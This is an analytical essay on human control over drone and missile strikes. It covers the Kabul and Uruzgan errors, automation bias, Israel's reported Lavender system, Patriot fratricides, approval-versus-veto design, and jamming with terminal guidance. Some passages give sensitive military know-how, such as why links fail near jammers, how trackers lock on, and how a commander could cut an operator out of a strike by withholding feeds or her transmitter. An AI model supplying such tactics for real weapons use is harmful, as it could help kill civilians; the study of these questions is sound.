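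The Air Force's inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, found no violation of the law of war. The Intercept (2021) reports that he blamed communication breakdowns and confirmation bias, the tendency to read new evidence as support for what one already believes. The team running the strike watched for eight hours and had many chances to discover its mistake, but each ordinary errand could also look like another step in a bomb plot.

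Said found evidence of a child in the video from two minutes before the missile launch. KTVZ's *Air Force review of Kabul strike that killed 10 civilians* reports him saying that the strike cell could not see it at the time. Air & Space Forces Magazine adds that he found it through careful study, without the pressure of the moment. A crew could have cancelled the strike in those two minutes, but nobody in the strike cell knew there was a reason to. Operators of the supporting aircraft could give the strike cell additional context only through a chat program.

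Confirmation bias may have continued after the strike. A spokesman said that day that large secondary explosions indicated the car had contained explosives, and that there was no sign yet of civilian casualties. But six of nine witnesses told the military's inquiry they had learned almost immediately that civilians in the area might have died, according to the Washington Examiner's *New documents show US knew botched Afghan strike killed civilians within hours*.

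Said warned against drawing conclusions about other drone strikes from the one in Kabul, because the strike cell was working quickly and expected another attack. Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* questions whether the problems were so unusual. The Uruzgan crew made similar mistakes, but two notorious failures are not enough to show how often crews misread what they see.

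### When the suggestion comes from a machine

Software could have helped in both cases, for instance by drawing a box around the child in Kabul. But it can also encourage automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it enough.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested how people respond to advice from AI in an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants tried to identify aircraft, then could change their answers after getting advice from a human analyst or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most likely to trust it too much, and this excess trust levelled off among people who knew the most. Whether participants changed their answers also depended on how difficult the task was and whether the researchers described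 the adviser as highly competent.

The participants were members of the public, and nobody would die if they misidentified an aircraft. The result still suggests that a short introduction to an AI targeting program might make operators trust it too much.

Operators accept advice selectively. The Predator crew at Uruzgan welcomed the screeners' reports of weapons and resented their reports of children. A crew might likewise trust software when it highlights a rifle but call it unreliable when it highlights a child.

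### Lavender and the 20-second check

In April 2024, the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham, citing six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, reported in +972 Magazine and Local Call that Israel's army had relied heavily on AI-generated target lists in Gaza. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, summarises the dispute that followed. Officers reportedly spent about 20 seconds on each recommendation from a system called Lavender and treated its output as equivalent to a human analyst's work. The disputed figures include a list of 37,000 people and an error rate of 10%.

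The Israeli military acknowledged that Lavender existed but described it as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. It said its systems were designed to aid human analysts rather than replace them, and called the reported figures "baseless in fact".

If the reported figures were right, one officer could have approved the whole list in about 206 hours, or about five working weeks, and some 3,700 people would have been on it by mistake. In 20 seconds, an officer could reject an obvious error but would have little chance of finding out whether the underlying intelligence was sound. A drone crew that later received one of those names would learn that a person had approved the target, but might not learn how long that person had spent on it.

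A longer check wouldn't necessarily be better. An officer who spends 200 seconds reading a summary by the program that recommended the target may learn only why the program recommended it.

### Ukraine and the United States in 2026

Ukraine's defence ministry says that software on some of its long-range drones now finds and marks targets. Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine uses AI to guide long-range drone strikes through electronic warfare* describes how this works on "middle strike" drones, which attack up to 200 kilometres behind the front. An operator flies the drone to a chosen area, where the software takes over. It searches the camera's video for military equipment, puts a tracking marker on anything it recognises as a valid target and steers the drone into its final dive.

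The ministry doesn't say in its description whether a person confirms the marker. If nobody confirms it, the operator's last real decision may be to send the drone into the area. If the operator does confirm it, she will probably look first at whatever the software has marked.

The ministry also says its software can distinguish real vehicles from decoys by their shape, surface and heat. Russian forces have responded by painting vehicles with zebra stripes, which experts say are meant to confuse the software. A person might well recognise a striped lorry that the software misses. If the software instead marks a civilian lorry as military and the operator has no time to look again, the error is more dangerous.

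The US military plans to use AI in more of the steps before a strike. Davidovic quotes its January 2026 strategy, in which it promises to develop AI agents for work "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". A few days later, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced a $100 million prize for software that would let people direct autonomous vehicles in plain language. A commander could then describe the result she wanted and leave the software to choose the sensors and vehicles. Davidovic says it is unclear how far the military has got with AI agents that combine battlefield data, so these plans are better evidence of its intentions than of what operators see today.

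### Preventing a refusal without an unlawful order

A commander who wants a crew to kill someone it would refuse to kill may find it easier to make the target look lawful than to tell the crew to fire anyway and risk disobedience. The commander gives an ordinary order, and the crew checks what is on its screen. The pilot consents because, like the pilot at the farmhouse whom nobody had told about the children, she sees no reason to refuse.

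The legal presumption that orders are lawful makes it harder for the operator to refuse a strike, because whoever controls the feed can hide the facts that would rebut it. If investigators later discover the deception, they may punish the person responsible, but by then the strike will have killed the people on the ground.

Someone could do this by altering images or presenting old footage as live, but withholding information is simpler. A commander could keep a second camera's video or an analyst's warning from the crew, and later blame a poor link or an overloaded filter. A forged image would give investigators evidence of intent, while a missing message would look much like the carelessness at Uruzgan. An AI system that supplied the labels could mislead a crew in the same ways.

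Deceiving a conventional Reaper crew would still be hard, because so many people watch its video. A deceiver would have to fool viewers like those who spotted the boy on the motorcycle, or keep them away. Reaper crews also often watch the scene after a strike, so they might discover the deception and distrust the next target. A military removes both obstacles if it replaces the analysts with software and reassigns the drone as soon as the missile lands, and it can do this simply to save money.

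### Testing four remedies

A second source helps most when it fails in different ways from the first. A camera on another drone may see a child whom a wall hides from the first camera, and a soldier on the ground may hear him. But if one program combines both sources before they reach the operator, whoever controls that program controls what she learns from either, so she needs to be able to open the second source herself.

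When software labels an object "rifle", raw video lets the operator check whether it looks like one. The video is more useful than a machine's explanation of the label, because such explanations can hide flaws, as LASR's *Human-In-The-Loop (HITL), the sticking plaster for AI security in defence* (2025) warns. But the crew at Uruzgan had raw video and still misread it. Raw video also takes time to watch, and someone could alter it before it reaches the screen.

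Militaries could also display how uncertain the software is. The Cove suggests that an operator read out the program's confidence score, the name of the model and the origin of its data, and that the commander acknowledge each one before authorising a strike. This would at least reveal when the data behind a target has no known origin.

A score can also mislead, because a program that is usually right about individuals can still be wrong about most of the people it marks. Suppose 10 fighters live among 990 civilians, and the program marks 90% of the fighters and 5% of the civilians. It will mark nine fighters and about 50 civilians, so fewer than one in six of the marked people is a fighter. A confidence score also doesn't account for a child outside the frame. And people can use uncertainty as an excuse, as the Predator pilot may have done when he changed "children" to "possible children".

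A second analyst offers the most protection against honest mistakes if she works independently. If two analysts each overlook a child one time in five, and their mistakes are unrelated, both will overlook him one time in 25. But if they watch the same video and he is outside the frame, both will miss him. The second analyst may also repeat the first one's mistake if she knows what the first one concluded, so she should record her own view before hearing the other. The Cove's proposed rules would require a second person to authorise riskier AI-recommended strikes and a legal officer to ask whether evidence independent of the AI shows that the target is lawful.

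The screeners at Uruzgan were second analysts, and they were right that the convoy was moving away. Their warning failed because it had to go through the crew whose judgement it contradicted. They may also have lacked the standing to insist. The Los Angeles Times (2011) reported that McHale was surprised to learn that the woman who led them was a civilian employee of a private contractor.

Adding people in different places can create more points at which a warning gets lost. The Los Angeles Times' *Multiple missteps led to drone killing U.S. troops in Afghanistan* describes a 2011 mission that relied on a drone crew in Nevada, an analyst in Indiana, a coordinator in California and Marines in Afghanistan. A second analyst therefore needs a direct line to the person who will fire and the authority to stop the strike. At Uruzgan, even the headquarters that had decided against an attack had no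 such direct line. To reach the commander at Khod, it would have had to send a chat message to the Predator crew in Nevada, whose pilot would then have radioed the JTAC to have the commander turn on his satellite phone.

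## Approving a strike versus vetoing one

One headquarters decided against attacking the Uruzgan convoy but couldn't tell the commander at Khod in time, so the helicopters fired. If he had needed that headquarters' approval, the same poor communications would have prevented the attack.

If the operator does nothing, a system that requires her approval will not fire, but a system that only lets her veto a strike will. Both designs can otherwise use the same operator and the same screen.

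### When the operator does nothing

Suppose software proposes a strike on a lorry and gives the operator 20 seconds to respond. She might not respond in time because she thinks the lorry could be an ambulance, because she is looking at another screen, or because a jammer cuts her control link after five seconds. In all three cases, the system holds fire if it needs her approval but fires if she only has a veto, even though doubt like hers in the first case should delay a strike.

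Whether a system fires by default also affects how hard it is to refuse a strike. To veto one, an operator has to be at her post, notice the proposal in time and press a button that works. If a whole shift stays at home in protest, a system that requires approval fires nothing, while a veto system carries out every strike it proposes.

If a strike requires the operator's approval, a commander who expects her to refuse has to persuade her, replace her, or forge her approval. If the strike goes ahead unless she vetoes it, he only has to keep her busy or send her out of the room.

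### A hundred proposed strikes

Suppose software proposes 100 strikes, of which 90 are sound and 10 are wrong, perhaps because the target is a civilian. The operator can review 60 of them in time, and her reviews are always right. If errors are equally common among the strikes she reviews and the rest, she reviews 54 sound strikes and 6 wrong ones, leaving 36 sound strikes and 4 wrong ones unreviewed.

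| Design | Sound strikes carried out | Wrong strikes carried out |
|---|---|---|
| Opt-in approval | 54 | 0 |
| Veto | 90 | 4 |
| Opt-in approval, but she approves half of what she can't review | 72 | 2 |
| Opt-in approval, but she approves everything she can't review | 90 | 4 |

The veto adds nine sound strikes for every wrong one, because that is the ratio among the proposals. Giving the operator more time doesn't change the ratio. If she could review 90 proposals, the veto would still add nine sound strikes and one wrong one. The choice between approval and veto therefore depends on how accurate the software is and on whether missing nine sound strikes is worse than carrying out one wrong one.

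Opt-in approval protects people only if the operator withholds approval from strikes she hasn't reviewed. Automation bias pushes her to approve them anyway, as does knowing that the software is usually right and that her commander may ask why she let 36 good targets go. If she starts approving unreviewed strikes by habit, the same strikes will go ahead as under the veto. The log will show 94 human approvals, and unless it also records what she looked at, an investigator won't know that 40 of them were for strikes she hadn't reviewed.

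Real operators also make mistakes when they do review a target. In July 1988, the crew of the American warship USS Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. Ding (2024) reports that the ship's combat system had correctly shown the aircraft climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending. Years earlier, an engineer had asked for a display of how fast an aircraft's altitude was changing, but his managers had turned him down. Requiring people to approve each shot wouldn't have corrected the crew's mistake.

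### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is an American ground-based system that shoots down aircraft and missiles, and its crew can switch it between two modes. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) explains that in semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises the shot, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator halts it. In both modes the operator can abort a missile in flight.

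A contractor's engineer told Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, that its automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Far fewer friendly aircraft fly there than in the airspace Patriot defends. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it instructed crews not to use the automatic mode. Crews used it against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991 because those engagements were too fast and complicated for step-by-step human control, and the Army came to rely on the automatic mode.

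During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft and provoked an attack by a third. The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the battery's computer classified the descending aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The Tornado's identification system didn't answer the battery's signal, probably because of a power failure that its crew couldn't see. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both men on board.

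It is uncertain which mode the Tornado battery was in. The ministry's summary doesn't name the mode, but it describes the crew as launching the missile, which suggests semi-automatic mode. Hawley, however, traces both fatal shootdowns to the Army's reliance on automatic mode. The summary's statement that the battery was operating "autonomously" refers to the crew working apart from its battalion headquarters, with poor communications, rather than to its firing mode.

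If the battery was in semi-automatic mode, the crew could have prevented the launch by waiting. In automatic mode, the crew would have had to intervene within the minute. The ministry found that if the crew had delayed, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft because its flight path was changing. But the Army trained Patriot crews to engage early and trust the system. US Central Command's investigation, reported in *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), concluded that the crew had followed its rules of engagement.

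Two days later, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, and the pilot destroyed the battery with a missile. Nobody was hurt. Ding's account doesn't give the battery's firing mode. The Patriot crew could have held its fire in either mode, but the pilot couldn't know whether it would.

After the Tornado's loss, commanders wanted another check before each shot. They left batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so none could fire until someone made it ready. This added an approval step to a veto system, though nobody had labelled it as permission to fire.

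On 2 April, Patriot radars showed an incoming missile that didn't exist. Ding explains that radars close together could produce such false tracks when they followed the same aircraft. According to Central Command's summary, as described in a press report in the AI Incident Database, a command centre mistook the path of a US Navy F/A-18 for a missile's. The officer in charge at battalion level ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The battery was in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired.

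On Hawley's account, the officer wanted only to prepare but approved a shot without realising it, because they either didn't know the battery's mode or had forgotten it. But Central Command's summary, quoted in the news report *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, says the staff "had to quickly launch a countermissile", which suggests they may have meant to fire.

The crew could still have aborted the interceptor in flight. An Army board found that they had enough evidence to do so and recommended a reprimand for the officer. Hawley considers this hindsight bias and doubts that the crew knew it was attacking an aircraft. The interceptor switched on its own seeker near the supposed missile, found the F/A-18 instead and killed the pilot. Even a careful reviewer who approved the shot would have been approving an attack on the supposed missile rather than on the F/A-18.

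The official American review, by the Defense Science Board (2005), called for more operator control, for reasons McCarthy (2013) summarises in *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*. The Army had designed Patriot to operate largely automatically against heavy missile attacks, but in 30 days of operations the batteries engaged only nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties. If the software had mistaken one sortie in 4,500 for a missile, it would have produced about as many false alarms as there were real missiles. Ding doubts that even experienced crews could have prevented many mistakes, because they had so little time and information to decide whether to overrule the system.

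After the second fatal shootdown, the Air Force required Patriot crews to get its specific authorisation for every shot, even in self-defence. Hawley says this effectively removed Patriot from combat, because a ballistic missile often arrives before a crew can get permission to fire. No more ballistic missiles came, so the Army never learned how much harm the stricter rule would have done.

### The military case for a veto

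In the worked example, 36 of the 90 sound strikes do not go ahead under opt-in approval. If those 90 strikes were meant to intercept missiles heading for a town, 36 missiles would get through. Hawley criticises Patriot, but he thinks a mass missile attack can require near-autonomous operation because operators who try to approve each shot would be overwhelmed. Lord Houghton similarly told a hearing of the House of Lords' Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee (2023) that some ships have to defend themselves faster than people can decide.

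The argument is much weaker for attacks on people, who, unlike incoming missiles, may surrender or turn out to be farmers carrying tools. Taniel Yusef, a campaigner for limits on autonomous weapons, told the committee that a ship's gun responds to a ballistic signature, while a person's status as a lawful target can change instantly. Her fellow witness Laura Nolan, a software engineer, said that the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots wasn't asking anyone to give up missile defence and was mainly concerned about weapons that use people as target profiles.

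Patriot shows that this division isn't a perfect safeguard, because software meant to attack objects can kill people if it mistakes a crewed aircraft for a missile. Nolan also warned against applying the lessons of missile defence to weapons that roam in search of targets. The crew of a defensive system is usually beside it and can look out of the window.

An attacker can often choose when to strike. Nolan gave the example of a tank column that a commander would rather hit when it reaches a ravine, so a machine's faster reaction helps little. A missed target may also come back into view, whereas nobody can undo a wrong strike. But some attacks on people are urgent. If an operator needs another minute to identify a mortar team, the team may fire on her comrades and move on. A commander might then accept one wrong strike in ten to avoid missing the other nine targets. Opponents of the veto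 have to admit that waiting for approval can kill soldiers, and its supporters have to justify the civilian deaths it would allow.

The veto's supporters also have to assume that the operator will notice mistakes. Hawley and Nolan both say people are very poor at supervising machines that are nearly always right. An American general described the Patriot operator's problem as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Making the software more reliable strengthens the case for letting it fire by default, but also makes the operator less likely to be paying attention when it errs. Hawley concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated.

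A military could reserve the veto for mass missile attacks and require approval at other times. It would then have to make sure that crews switched back to approval afterwards. The Army's experience between 1984 and 2003 is discouraging, because crews went from avoiding Patriot's automatic mode to relying on it, even though the feared mass attack never came in Iraq.

### How many strikes one yes covers

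Many designs combine approval with a veto. An operator approves something in advance, software carries it out, and she may be able to stop it. She keeps less of her power to approve strikes when one approval covers many of them.

| What the operator approves | Example | Strikes that one yes covers |
|---|---|---|
| One target | An interceptor attacks the drone she has confirmed | One |
| A class of targets | Drones attack any rocket launcher they recognise | As many as the drones find and have weapons for |
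| An area | A sentry gun fires at anything that moves inside a boundary | As many as enter, while the gun has ammunition |
| A period | A missile battery stays in automatic mode for ten minutes | Every target the battery engages in those ten minutes |

Ukraine's LITAVR interceptor uses the narrowest kind of approval, in which the operator approves one strike at a time. *Defender Media shows video of how terminal guidance system works*, published by Censor.NET, explains that the operator visually confirms a target up to two kilometres away and presses a button marked "Intercept". The drone then steers itself, but the pilot can still control its thrust and detonate it. Its intended targets are Russian attack drones with nobody on board.

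The sentry gun example comes from the encyclopedia entry *Warfare* (2026). The operator approves all the gun's shots in advance by switching it on. She can switch it off, but if someone walks into the area, the gun may kill them before she reacts.

A commander can combine these limits. Suppose she approves attacks on armoured vehicles in a ten-kilometre square for the next two hours, and launches 20 drones that can each destroy one vehicle. This one approval covers up to 20 strikes. If one proposed strike in ten is wrong, as in the earlier example, about two of the 20 would be wrong. If she changes her mind after the third strike, she has to act to prevent the remaining 17. After her initial approval, she can only veto strikes, and only while she has a link to the drones.

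A shorter approval period restores some of the operator's power to refuse by doing nothing. If the approval lapses every ten minutes, somebody has to say yes 12 times in two hours, and attacks stop within ten minutes if the operator refuses or falls asleep. Where targets are close together, 20 drones could strike within ten minutes, so a limit on the number of strikes would protect people better. Nolan told the committee that limits on time, space and target profiles were extremely important. She also said a commander can hardly predict the harm to civilians when the weapon chooses the exact target, time and place.

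Limits help only if the machine carries out the approval as the operator meant it. Nolan retold a story from the safety researcher Nancy Leveson about a pilot who selected a dummy missile in a training exercise. The aircraft's software detected an obstruction in front of that missile and switched to a live one, which the pilot fired as a practice shot.

Some military researchers want broader approvals. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) argue that the usual idea of human control amounts to micromanaging machines and limits what capable ones can do. They favour an approach closer to mission command, in which a commander states a purpose and constraints and trusts subordinates to work out the details. But human subordinates can each object when the details turn out badly. A commander who gives a broad order to 20 drones instead of 20 pilots loses 20 people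 who could decline a shot, and may be the only person left who can refuse.

An abort button partly makes up for a broad approval. But it only lets the operator veto a strike, so it is a poor substitute for approving each one, though still useful alongside that approval.

### When the link fails after approval

If the link fails before an operator has approved a strike, an opt-in system shouldn't fire. If the link fails after approval, designers can have the weapon return, wait or continue.

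If a drone returns when it loses its link, the lost link cancels the operator's approval. This protects anyone who has walked into the target area since the operator last saw it, but it also lets an enemy stop the attack with a jammer. A drone that can't land safely with its explosives would need somewhere harmless to crash.

A waiting drone circles until the link comes back and then sends the approval request again. This suits an aircraft that can stay up for many hours better than a LITAVR, which can fly for 15 minutes at most, and it does not work for any drone in its final dive.

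A drone that continues after losing its link acts on the operator's last approval as if it were still valid. If she confirmed a tank five seconds before impact, little is likely to have changed. But if she approved a class of targets for two hours and the link fails after ten minutes, the drones could go on choosing targets for another 110 minutes with nobody able to stop them. Designers could let a drone continue only against a confirmed target, for a few seconds at most, and make it return in every other case.

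A system that relies on a veto needs a stricter rule for lost links, because losing the link removes its only human check. The system should stop firing until the operator can reach it again. A missile battery under mass attack might have to be an exception, which is one reason to keep its crew close by and connected by cable.

Whether drones return or continue when they lose their link also matters if the operator's own side might cut it. A commander who expects the operator to call off an attack could switch off her transmitter. If the drones then continue, he has removed her from the decision without giving her an order she could refuse. This wouldn't work with drones that return, because cutting the link would also end the strike.

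## Jamming, signal delay and automatic guidance to the target

Jamming often cuts an FPV pilot's link in the last few hundred metres of a flight. Terminal guidance can then finish the attack without her, whereas a fibre-optic cable would have kept her in control to the end. So jamming limits an army's choices but doesn't always force it to automate.

### Why the link fails close to the target

A radio signal weakens with the square of the distance. If an operator is 10 kilometres from the target and the enemy has put an equally powerful jammer beside it, a drone halfway there receives the operator's commands and the jammer's noise at equal strength. A kilometre from the target, the drone is nine times as far from the operator as from the jammer, so the noise is 81 times stronger than the commands. At 100 metres, it is nearly 10,000 times stronger. Even a jammer with a hundredth of the operator's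 power would produce noise almost 100 times stronger than the commands there.

A small jammer can protect a vehicle because the drone has to fly close to it. Kostiuk and colleagues report that jammers shrank during 2023 from systems on multi-tonne trucks to personal devices weighing one to 30 kilograms. Frequency hopping and better antennas let a pilot keep control for longer, but the jammer still has the advantage of being close to the drone.

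A drone can also lose its signal as it descends, because it drops below the radio horizon, the height below which the ground or something on it blocks the signal. If a row of 15-metre trees stands a kilometre in front of the target and the operator's antenna is on a five-metre mast, the drone loses its direct path to the antenna about 16 metres above the ground. This happens just as the pilot is trying to hit a vehicle or turn away from it.

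The radio link between operator and drone can fail in one direction before the other. A jammer beside the target drowns out commands at the drone's receiver, but the operator's receiver is kilometres away, where the noise is much weaker. The operator may therefore still receive video after she has lost control, and see a child in the drone's path without being able to steer away. If the video fails first, she may still be able to turn the drone away, but she won't see anything new that would give her a reason to.

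Many weapons need satellite navigation, so jamming can affect them even without an operator. Nobody steers Excalibur, a satellite-guided artillery shell, after it is fired, but Kostiuk and colleagues say that Russian electronic warfare cut its accuracy from 70% to 6% at the height of Ukraine's 2023 offensive.

### Delay on satellite-controlled aircraft

A Reaper's signals spend half a second travelling by satellite, and encoding, relays and the pilot's reaction time add to the delay. If her command takes effect two seconds after the event she is responding to, a car travelling at 60 kilometres an hour will have moved 33 metres, so she couldn't reliably steer a missile into it by hand.

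The Hellfire missile deals with signal delay by steering itself towards the laser spot, while the crew decides where to put the spot. Delay has therefore required automatic steering for years, but not software that chooses the target.

Signal delay also shortens the time in which anyone can call off a strike. A two-second delay leaves 28 seconds of a 30-second missile flight, but it would use up most of an FPV drone's three-second dive. With that delay, a pilot who saw a man raise his hands two seconds before impact would react too late.

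Satellites in low orbit greatly reduce the delay, but the pilot's reaction time stays the same. If a satellite passes overhead at 550 kilometres, the picture and the command together travel about 2,200 kilometres, which takes less than a hundredth of a second. Processing and ground networks add to this, and Kostiuk and colleagues still list Starlink's latency as one reason Ukrainian forces need other links at short range. One expert quoted in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* said that software takes over when the operator cannot fully control the weapon because of distance or the need to respond within fractions of a second.

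### How terminal guidance works

A drone with terminal guidance carries a small computer and a camera alongside its normal flight controls. Once the pilot has marked a target on her screen, the software compares each new picture with the last, works out where the target has moved and corrects the drone's course, whether or not the drone still has a link to her.

Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage* describes a Ukrainian drone's video, which Russian forces reportedly intercepted. The drone lost its signal several times on the way. At 56 seconds, the screen showed that it was waiting for confirmation of the target. Six seconds later it had locked on, and the display changed from "Aim" to "Attacking". From then on, the drone needed no further input from its pilot.

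This system still depends on a pilot to get close enough. If the jammer cuts the link before she marks a target, the mission may fail. She also cannot use it to pick out a weak point on an armoured vehicle, which a skilled pilot may be able to hit under manual control.

The simplest trackers follow the contrast between a marked patch of the image and its background. They need no training and cannot identify what is in the patch, so they will follow a school bus just as they would a tank. More advanced trackers use machine learning to classify objects, which helps them stay locked on when smoke or trees clutter the image.

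A trained tracker can also correct the pilot's aim. In *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (Pavlov and Hunder, 2025), a Ukrainian pilot with the call sign Mex said his system had a "memory bank" of motorcycles, cars and other objects. If he set a point two or three kilometres from a car during the approach, the drone would adjust to the car. This helps when the picture is poor, but it means the software selects the object. If two cars were on the road, it could adjust to the wrong one after the link had failed.

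Mex said his unit couldn't have made its 20-kilometre strike on what appeared to be a Russian tank without the system. People in the industry told Pavlov and Hunder that the software often still needed improvement and that its performance varied with battlefield conditions.

### TFL-1 and the evidence on hit rates

TFL-1, a module from the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law, takes over guidance from the pilot for the last 400 to 500 metres, or 14 to 18 seconds at 100 kilometres an hour. According to UAS Vision's *$100 AI Upgrade Gives Ukrainian FPV Drones Last-Meter Accuracy in Heavy Jamming*, it costs less than $100, under a tenth of the price of a typical FPV drone, and about 20 brigades use it. *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) dates the large-scale use of AI targeting on FPV drones to 2025.

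The module scored ten hits in ten early trial launches but did less well in combat. The 412th Nemesis brigade bought 100 modules and reported a success rate of about 50% in its first 20 uses. With so few flights, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 27% to 73%.

For comparison, Jakub Jajcay, a Slovak volunteer who served for six months from late 2024 in a Ukrainian team flying ordinary FPV drones, wrote in War on the Rocks that 43% of the team's sorties hit the intended target. The Nemesis figure isn't clearly better. The two units may also have faced different jamming and chosen different targets, so a proper test would have the same crews fly drones with and without the module against similar targets.

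Jajcay's success rate falls to between 20% and 30% if he counts missions that commanders requested but his team declined. These figures imply that the team declined between 30% and just over half of all requests. It did so for practical reasons, such as bad weather, faulty equipment and electronic interference. But when crews decline this many missions, a pilot who secretly refuses one and blames jamming attracts little attention. Terminal guidance weakens that excuse, because the commander can tell her to mark the target and let the software steer the drone to it.

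Automatic guidance may also make the operator easier to replace. UAS Vision reports that new operators can learn to use TFL-1 in about ten seconds. Somebody still has to fly the drone most of the way, but the final dive through interference takes less skill than before.

Ukraine's defence ministry has run a larger trial with the state-backed technology cluster Brave1. According to *Ministry of Defense and Brave1 tested AI-guided drones*, published by Censor.NET, drones from seven companies each had to fly two kilometres, lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. Six companies passed by hitting the vehicle in at least two of three attempts, and the ministry recommended buying their products.

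This is better evidence than a company's own demonstration, though three attempts can't establish a hit rate. A drone that hits half the time has a 50% chance of passing such a test. The ministry, which also has an interest in showing progress, said that hits by AI-guided drones had increased tenfold since the start of the year. Hits could rise that much without better accuracy if units used many more of these drones.

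### Hornet and other middle-strike drones

In 2026, Ukraine began using AI guidance at scale on fixed-wing "middle-strike" drones, including the US-developed Hornet. Axe says that in the spring these drones began relentlessly striking Russian supply convoys up to about 150 miles behind the front. RSIS's *Intermediate-Range Strike Drones* (2026) puts their price in the thousands of dollars and cites 130 strikes on Russian logistics vehicles that analysts identified in May 2026. The campaign was therefore large, but the figure doesn't cover how many drones missed or what else they hit.

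It is unclear how much of the decision to strike Hornet operators keep. RSIS calls the drones' homing semi-autonomous but also claims that the guidance eliminates the need for a communications link. Both statements could be true of the final approach. But earlier in the flight, an operator needs a link to see and pick out a lorry 150 kilometres away. Without one, either someone chose the lorry before launch or the software found it.

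UNN's expert thought that AI was helping to select and recognise targets in practically every long-range attack on Russian logistics that Ukrainian drone units had shown, but he expected drones to need operators for some time. An operator could guide a drone to the right area, he said, and let it search from there if contact failed. But an error during a 200-kilometre flight without an operator could endanger civilians or the drone's own side.

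Civilians in occupied territory may use the same roads as military convoys. A tank near the front is almost certainly a military target, but a white van on a highway 100 kilometres behind the front might be carrying ammunition or bread. To decide whether to refuse the strike, the operator needs a clear picture of the van and enough time to study it. Automatic guidance could let her concentrate on that decision instead of steering, provided her link to the drone lasts until she has made it.

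### Keeping the pilot on a cable

A fibre-optic drone's commands and video travel along its cable as light, so jammers, hills and trees can't block them. Delay along the cable is negligible. Pilots can fly these drones through trenches and inside buildings without losing control.

Forces News' *Are Ukrainian and Russian electronic jamming-resistant drones unstoppable?* describes the pictures from these drones as crystal clear and says Russia uses thousands of them. A pilot who sees clearly until impact has a better chance of noticing a civilian or a surrendering soldier and can still steer away, though she may choose not to. The better picture also helps Russian pilots who hunt civilians.

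The spool of cable adds weight, takes up capacity that could carry explosive, and makes the drone slower and harder to control. The cable can snag on a branch or a ruined building, and cutting it makes the drone inoperable. Range depends on how much cable the drone can carry. Kostiuk and colleagues give cable lengths of 5 to 15 kilometres for the drones that appeared in 2024. They say Russian models now fly 10 to 25 kilometres, with some reports of 50 or even 65.

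Ukraine began experimenting with fibre-optic drones in 2022 but struggled to scale up production. Russia saw the technology and rapidly increased its own production from November 2024. According to Euromaidan Press, terminal guidance may be cheaper than fibre optics, and it lets the drone carry a heavier payload.

An army can therefore use a cable to strike at front-line distances despite jamming, while the pilot keeps control. It can't yet rely on a cable to reach a convoy 150 kilometres away, and a long cable makes it awkward to hit a fast vehicle among trees. Some units will accept those limits on some missions and use guidance software on others.

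### What jamming requires and what it only rewards

Engineers can automate a strike in three steps, which people often run together because the same camera and computer may perform all of them.

| Step | What the software does | What a person still decides | Does jamming require it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance | Steers towards a marked target | Which target to attack | Sometimes, if a radio-controlled drone must hit a moving target after losing its link |
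| Recognition | Classifies objects and finds a marked target again after losing sight of it | Which target to attack, if the software finds the right one | Rarely, though it makes the lock more reliable |
| Selection | Searches an area and chooses what to attack | Where to launch, and what kind of target to attack | Only to hit a moving target that no working link can reach |

The case for automatic guidance is strongest when the target is a moving vehicle that carries a jammer. A pilot flying the drone by radio will probably lose control before impact, and the vehicle won't stay where she last saw it, so the drone needs some way to follow it. Even then, automatic guidance isn't the only option, because the pilot could steer through a cable within its range, or somebody else could keep a laser on the target for the drone to follow.

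When a marked vehicle disappears behind smoke and then comes back into view, trained recognition software might find it again where a simple tracker would follow something else. This could protect bystanders as well as improve the hit rate. Designers could also protect bystanders by having the drone abandon the attack when it loses the lock, but this would waste drones and let some legitimate targets escape. An army that wants to avoid both losses therefore usually benefits from recognition.

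*Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ*, a study of Russia's autonomous long-range weapons by the Ukrainian organisations Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN, makes the best argument that jamming requires weapons to select their own targets. Without satellites like Starlink's or a complicated network of radio relays, an army can strike deep behind the front only at coordinates it already knows. A weapon that finds its own targets can also attack moving ones. Molfar and AIN think this is why Russia is deliberately moving towards full autonomy.

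Automatic target selection makes these strikes possible, but an army has to want them badly enough to give up human approval. It could instead build relays, get access to satellites, wait until the convoy stops at a known depot or leave it alone. Each of these options costs money or means missing opportunities, and a general whose troops are dying because enemy supplies get through may not care whether autonomy is strictly necessary or only useful. The case for automatic selection is weaker still for bridges, factories and fuel depots, because their coordinates don't change.

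Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN also argue that existing civilian computers are good enough for the last step and that cheap weapons in large numbers can make up for a 25% error rate. Launching more drones can make up for those that crash in a field, but it makes things worse if the errors are attacks on the wrong people. If an army launched 1,000 such drones and a quarter chose the wrong target, it would attack 250 wrong targets.

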